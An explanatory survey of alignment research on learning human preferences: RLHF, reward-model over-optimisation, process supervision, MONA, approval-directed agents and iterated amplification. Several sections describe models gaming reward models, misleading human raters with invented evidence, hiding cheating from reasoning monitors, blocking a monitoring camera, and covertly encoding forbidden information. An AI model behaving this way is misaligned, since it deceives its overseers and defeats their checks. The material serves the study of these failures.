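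Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in this idea. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning could end up wanting coffee itself. The second is that the method assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, which is often a poor way to teach. They propose a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot watches what the human does, updates its beliefs about the reward, and acts on them.

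In their example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumed the human was choosing as if alone would conclude that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that both are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

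The robot's uncertainty gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to pay attention. In simulations of a robot navigating a grid, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert demonstrations. The original method required a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. But a robot can learn from a fallible person only if it has some idea of how that person makes mistakes.

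### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reward

Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, or may prefer coffee and always choose the option they like least, and their choices would be the same either way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy, so the behaviour we see is $\pi=p(R)$. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as $p$ would treat its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

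$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

If $p$ is perfectly rational, $-p$ always picks the worst option. A rational person with reward $R$ therefore acts the same in every situation as a perfectly self-defeating person with reward $-R$, so we can't tell them apart by observing them, however much we observe. An AI that settled on the wrong description would try to give the person the opposite of what they want.

Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and flipping both signs adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are even shorter than the sensible one. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed set of habits. In another, the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, so a machine that maximised their reward would simply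 copy them. A realistic account of human biases takes a much longer program.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the algebra because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so the paper has to limit the claim to "reasonable" languages. People also constantly work out what others want and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which a machine could not learn from behaviour alone. That seems logically right to me, but the shared assumptions make the problem less hopeless than it first sounds.

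A developer can rule out the possibility that a person is self-defeating by assuming that people usually choose better than at random. Separating what someone wants from their repeated mistakes is much harder.

Christiano finds the same difficulty in getting an AI to outperform the person it learns from. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do in every situation. He considers even this version wide open. A more accurate model of the person doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate one would only reproduce what the person does. To do better, the AI needs to know which of the person's choices are mistakes.

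Existing models of human error are crude. In a common one, people choose at random, with a bias towards better options. Christiano thinks this kind of model can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. If someone with a toothache puts off going to the dentist every week for a year, a model that allows only for random mistakes implies that they would rather have the toothache than go.

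### Learning from comparisons

Instead of watching people act, developers can ask them to judge. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. A reward model gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the raters' choices through the formula

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B-r_A)}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that they choose A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and a gap of 2 points raises it to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. If raters choose A more often than the formula predicts, training widens the gap.

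The developers then use the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, usually with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The whole procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard way to fit language models to human preferences.

Learning from comparisons still requires a model of human error. The formula is the crude model that Christiano describes, applied to two options. In this model, raters tend to choose the better answer, and their mistakes are random but more frequent when the answers are close in quality. If most raters are impressed by confident writing, the reward model learns that confident answers are better.

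Still, this method can train a policy to outperform the people who train it, because judging a result is often easier than producing it, as in Wei's example of a website. Raters would need to know more about how to do the task if they had to approve individual actions. The reward model can also score far more attempts than people have time to read.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* acknowledges that judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. For example, a person needs to know the answer to judge a bare "yes" or "no". The paper argues that judging becomes easier if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, it proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AIs trained through reward modelling help people evaluate the next AI.

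### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model only approximates its raters' judgements, and reinforcement learning finds the answers that the model overrates. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

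They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they go wrong. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the gold score is back where it started, and beyond that the optimised answers are worse than the original ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held up to $n=60{,}000$.

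Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. In a simple model with bell-shaped noise, selecting for a high score partly selects for luck, so the true gains fall short of the predicted ones but never turn into losses.

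Those models are now old and small, but later work found similar behaviour in newer methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of those answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain is at most

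$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

This is because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer is relevant ($p=1$), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this part of the limit by only about 37%. The formula also suggests that once $K$ passes roughly $\ln(pM)$, more drift risks over-optimisation without raising the limit.

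Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\ln M$ fitted the best gains very well. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ itself fitted about equally well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows the square root exactly.

### Retraining the reward model

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds should add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four should help as much as going from one to two.

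Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated judge. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy drifted more than about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. It worked best to train the reward model on the comparisons from every round and restart the policy from its original version each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

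So retraining is a good way to fix a reward model that disagrees with its judge. But in all of these simulations the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments don't cover cases where labellers choose something that only appears to be what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### When the judge is the one deceived

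Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against imperfect judgements makes a model better at fooling real people. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Both tasks used models with 7 billion parameters.

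For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

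Thirty-five people recruited online then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the raters' verdicts:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
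|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so they hadn't become careless.

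The question-answering results are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. Because the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not check its answers, training could reward only persuasiveness.

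Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, it learned little but still did not reward hack, so the cuts may not fully explain the earlier reward hacking.

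*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that it withheld the passage deliberately because real raters don't have time to check long articles. The original paper doesn't mention either choice, which undermines its claim to have studied standard practice.

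The programming result holds up better. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but the critics would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The question-answering experiment still shows that a model learns to persuade when it can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise one. Neither team tested the case that matters more for problems beyond human ability, in which the model can find the answer but the judge can't check it.

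Retraining doesn't solve this problem, because the new comparisons come from the same deceived raters. Suppose an honest answer is better than a misleading one, but the misleading answer looks better to raters by one point, so they choose it 73% of the time. The reward model can estimate that one-point gap roughly from a hundred comparisons and almost exactly from a million, so more comparisons make it reward the misleading answer more reliably.

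New comparisons would help if the raters found out about the deception between rounds, for instance when a program they had approved crashed in use. That correction comes too late when an answer takes years to check, and it may never come if the AI controls what the raters see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that predicts what cameras will show after different actions and picks the actions whose footage looks best to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people no matter what is really happening. A reward model retrained on people's verdicts about that footage would keep rewarding the tampering.

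## Does it help to approve each step instead of rewarding the result?

A judge who sees only a finished answer can be wrong about how the AI reached it, so some researchers propose judging the steps instead. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) urged developers to move in this direction early and credited the idea mostly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

Process supervision rewards each step of a model's written reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. An approval-directed agent applies the same idea to actions. It takes whichever action an overseer would rate highest after careful thought, and gets no extra reward if the action later turns out well.

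### Rewarding steps of reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. People read the model's solutions next to a reference solution and marked the first serious mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether the final answer was right. Each system then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

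| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
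| Copying, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning on the step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome supervision produced nearly as many right answers as approving each step, and it needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But more of those right answers came from bad reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the model must work out how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer.

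The outcome reward model did about as well as the one trained on steps. The raters disagreed too often for the small differences at the bottom of the table to mean much. The outcome model's scores matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings a bad step can improve the measured result, as when manipulating a user raises the user's reported satisfaction.

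Step labels made a clearer difference on harder problems. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues (2023) with first showing that a reward model checking individual steps improves mathematical reasoning. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human judgements of steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to choose among many attempts at each problem. It chose correct solutions for 78% of a representative sample of the problems, significantly more than a reward model trained on final answers.

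In both studies, people could understand the problems well enough to mark the steps.

### Training against a step-level reward model

Choosing among finished solutions puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it does. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that step-level models guide a search better than outcome models, but cost more to train and are easier to exploit. DeepSeek tried step-level models early in developing R1 but gave them up, partly because of reward hacking. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct.

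In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME math problems, using the scores of a step-level reward model as the only reward. With the Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style.

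The researchers used a second reward model, from the Qwen family, to look for the first wrong step in each solution, and they scored the solution by its worst step. Within 100 updates, the policy was earning a perfect score by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistakes but doesn't solve anything.

This was a harsh test, because a model that small can hardly solve AIME problems and so had little good reasoning to reinforce. But the failure also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model learned to repeat the same critique. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

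Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step-level supervision with a check on the final answer, which would catch the empty solution. That isn't possible when nobody can check the final answer, which is when step-level supervision would be most useful. There is little evidence about how well it works in that case. *PRO-Step* notes that most of the research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing step-level models typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH.

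Expert labels are also expensive. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model that scores each step of reasoning on questions such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. They had 351,000 chains of reasoning, too many for biologists to mark, so they used machine labels. Some came from language models acting as judges, and others from having a model finish the reasoning several times from a given step and counting how often it reached the known answer. The second method is a form of outcome supervision even though it labels steps, because a step counts as good if it tends to lead to the right answer.

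### Reasoning that hides its purpose

Rewarding visible reasoning can also make it less informative. Baker and colleagues, who caught OpenAI's model skipping its tests, tried penalising a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. They found that with enough of this training, a model can learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

This follows naturally from combining the two rewards. If cheating still earns the reward for passing the tests, a model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, and only the second keeps both rewards. If the model hides its cheating, the developer also loses a useful warning sign. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that a model's written steps need not match the computation that produces its answer.

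### Acting on approval

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes an AI called Arthur with an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't need to actually rate most actions, so he can oversee many agents at once.

How Hugh rates actions can determine whether Arthur takes a dangerous risk. Suppose Arthur must either drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing or take a detour, and he believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh penalise excessive caution only slightly. If Hugh gives a needless detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.995, compared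 with 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur takes the detour.

Christiano thinks this design would "fail gracefully" if it contained mistakes. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur just does lazy work, which people would soon notice. The policy that wrote one empty sentence failed in roughly this way.

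The claim is less convincing when Hugh is careful but mistaken. Christiano admitted that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. He proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur never looks for errors in Hugh's ratings. He thought the most important open question about the proposal was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent like this, with no goals anywhere inside it.

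### Removing the reward for later consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training method for language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step $i$ to increase the expected value of

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T$$

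where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA replaces this sum with

$$r^I_i+r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The AI can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer expected each step to be useful.

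Process supervision alone usually adds the step rewards together, so training still reinforces an early step that makes a later reward easier to get. In one of MONA's tests, an agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task once a box goes in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. The ordinary sum credits the blocking move with part of the second box's reward, while MONA credits it with only −0.01 plus the overseer's rating of that move. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the agent trained with MONA didn't.

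The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem thoroughly. This reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing, so writing easy tests increased the total reward. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that passed them but did badly on hidden, better tests. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit the test-writing step with the program's later success. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests and higher on the hidden ones. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

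In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It praised "a very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant, whom the data marked for acceptance, but wrote that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration" for an English applicant with the same finances. Models trained with MONA got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not change their decisions.

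The model hid information about nationality when a monitor penalised mentions of it, but also when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so this may not be another case of a penalty teaching concealment.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens next. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the smuggling returned. The same problem would affect step labels like those Chan and colleagues got by finishing the reasoning and checking the answer.

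MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Each step must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it may reduce performance and developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking in other ways.

### Must the overseer understand the plan?

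An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and its overseer. Christiano acknowledges that the weaker of the two therefore limits the quality of the agent's decisions. In chess, the agent would play the moves its overseer thinks are good. MONA would have had great difficulty learning the AlphaGo move that no human would have recommended.

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that an overseer may be unable to judge an AI's steps. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's plan for training approval-directed agents.) Suppose an AI inventing new nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what that means, so cannot say whether it is worth trying. The AI may also need to evaluate billions of plans, far too many for a person,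 so it would have to consult a learned imitation of the overseer. That imitation would be no better at judging unfamiliar ideas and might make new mistakes.

The objection applies more to judging whether a step is useful than to judging whether it is correct. Lean can confirm every line of a proof even if no one knows why the line is there. But a reward that only penalizes mistakes doesn't encourage useful steps, as the policy that wrote one empty sentence shows. Training also has to reward the correct steps that help solve the problem, and if results can't be used to identify them, the overseer has to.

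That still leaves some room to outperform the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do by taking over after each action, a perfectly trained MONA policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. This is because the policy can always take the action the expert would take, and it chooses a different one only if the expert would do at least as well by taking over afterwards. The proof doesn't apply to the nanotechnology example, where no expert could make the required prediction.

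Byrnes suggests a different route to approval-directed agents, based on human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval later by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But while considering the plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and so is less likely to go through with it. Byrnes attributes this to a hypothetical innate reward in the human brain, and thinks an AI that works like a brain might have something similar.

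The imagined overseer wouldn't need to understand the AI's technical work. In the comments on the post, Byrnes says a string theorist might take pride in living up to the ideals of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could evaluate string theory. Imagined approval could make an AI honest about its nanotechnology, but the AI would need some other training signal to learn which nanotechnology works. A commenter asks what would correct the AI if the approval it imagined drifted from what is good. Byrnes says he has no complete plan yet.

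Christiano's reply is to make the overseer more capable. Hugh could spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a second, or rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore next. Billions of small approved decisions could produce a system much smarter than Hugh, but they could also lead to choices too subtle for him to understand, which would make it less certain that he would approve of the overall result.

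Hugh could also have assistants, including AIs he already trusts, and each approved agent could help him oversee a more powerful one. Uesato and colleagues agree that step-by-step approval needs this kind of help to compete with rewarding results. For example, a program can improve a chip's layout by measuring its power use and area, but approving each design choice takes detailed expert knowledge.

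Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could pay a research team to predict whether an action will be useful, or set up a market where people bet on it. They also warn that in the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the summary and so reward the AI for hiding the nationality in it.

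## Can a problem too hard for people be built up from parts they can answer?

An overseer who needs help from AI faces a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody yet has a trustworthy AI good enough to help. Iterated amplification tries to improve the overseer and the AI together. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. The model then learns to give the person's final answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions.

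OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the method assumes a person who can't do the whole task can still break any piece of it into smaller pieces, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. Someone defending a computer network, for example, could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After enough splitting, the person only has to decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

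### How the training works

Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$ and the model $X$. They write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the system made up of $H$ and several copies of $X$. To answer a question $Q$, $H$ asks $X$ a subquestion, uses the answer to choose the next one, and gives a final answer $A$ after a fixed number of subquestions.

Asking a person to do this for every training example would cost too much, so a second model, $H'$, learns to predict the person's decisions. Four processes run in parallel:

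1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with the help of $X$, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
2. $H'$ learns from these records to choose subquestions and combine answers as $H$ does.
3. $H'$ takes over the person's role and answers many more questions with the help of $X$.
4. $X$ learns to go straight from each of those questions to its final answer.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can answer only questions that need no help. $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then use $X$'s help to answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns to answer too. As this repeats, $H$ with $X$'s help stays slightly ahead of $X$ alone, and $X$ keeps catching up.

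The loop resembles expert iteration, in which AlphaZero's network learned from its own search, but it has no external check like the result of a game. The only standard for a good answer comes from the questions $H$ chooses to ask and how $H$ weighs the replies. To compare two designs for a transit system, $H$ might ask about cost, usefulness and risks, and the question about usefulness might lead to others about waiting times and particular groups of passengers. Deciding how much money a shorter wait is worth is a value judgement, and the hope is that $X$ learns such judgements along with the facts.

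If $X$ imitated perfectly, consulting $X$ would be like consulting another copy of $H$, who could consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and has used it as his best precise definition of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. Real people could never run this tree of consultations, because if each person asked ten questions, the sixth level down would need a million people. Amplification is meant to approximate the tree by splitting each question only once per round and training $X$ to stand in for the levels below.

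### A shuffled deck

One of the 2018 tasks involves permutations. A permutation is a fixed way of rearranging things, like a machine that shuffles a deck of 64 cards in exactly the same way every time. Write $\sigma(x)$ for the place where one shuffle puts the card from place $x$, and $\sigma^k(x)$ for its place after $k$ shuffles. The task is to find $\sigma^k(x)$, and $H$ splits it with the rule

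$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

To find where 64 shuffles move the card in place 5, $H$ first asks $X$ where 32 shuffles move it. If $X$ answers 17, $H$ asks where 32 shuffles move the card in place 17, and the reply is the final answer. Each question about 32 shuffles splits into two about 16 in the same way, and so on. After six halvings, $H$ only needs to look up what a single shuffle does.

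Splitting the question all the way down would take $2^6=64$ lookups, as many as following the card through one shuffle at a time. Training reduces this work because once $X$ can answer questions about 32 shuffles directly, $H$ needs only two answers from it.

The other four tasks were similar puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points or working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the correct answers. Models trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast without those answers, though they used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification consulted $H$ only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it.

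$H$ was a hand-written program, however, not a person, and it already contained a good way to split each task. The experiment therefore showed that the loop can work without being given correct answers when somebody knows how to divide the problem. Christiano and colleagues say that it gives no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real problems. They had also chosen a range of training questions that covered every subquestion $H$ would produce, which would be much harder to do for city planning.

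They had reasons to expect that real problems could be split into parts. Organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to organise than employees, since the copies have no office politics and can work one after another. The division doesn't have to be efficient either. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, a single copy can still learn from them.

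### People working on small pieces

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested the idea with people. It called the approach factored cognition. People solve a hard problem by working on small, self-contained parts, and each person can do their part without knowing the whole problem.

In the first trials (Ought, 2018), groups of seven to ten people mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one small part of the work at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person 5–10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. The groups finished only a few in the hour they had, though Ought believed they could have solved many or all with more time. Amplification would need this extra time only during training, since the finished model answers directly.

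Ought also asked programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay, each working for ten minutes before passing notes and code to someone new. Goldhaber and Evans, in *solving math problems by relay*, report that 103 people attempted 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, a one-line bug remained until the 41st and last player because nobody had enough time to find it. One player recalled sometimes spending all ten minutes reading, and making the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players couldn't have solved these problems alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from dividing the work.

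Ought then switched from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces, partly because answering any interesting question took an enormous tree of subquestions. Judging also needed large trees. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an experiment in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. Every question to the experts became a new problem for another judge. In one case, 22 people worked on a tree for more than two months without reaching a verdict.

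In its next experiment, Ought (2020) used much smaller trees. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or false, then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Other people each judged a single step without seeing the rest, and a claim passed only if every step did. This method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for judgements of the claim alone.

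That is weak evidence, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results. Two other reasonable rules gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and some errors came from splitting the problem into parts. For example, one false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. Quotations calling them "kids" and "brats" supported it, but the evidence that they were older was spread across the review, so no short quotation could capture it. In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the researcher Wei Dai called the results inconclusive and asked whether there were later ones, since he had found none.

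### Summaries of summaries

The most substantial early test with a trained model also had trouble with scattered evidence. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words, although it could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until only one summary was left.

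People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model. They compared each summary only with the text the model had just condensed, so they didn't need to read the book. Working from whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

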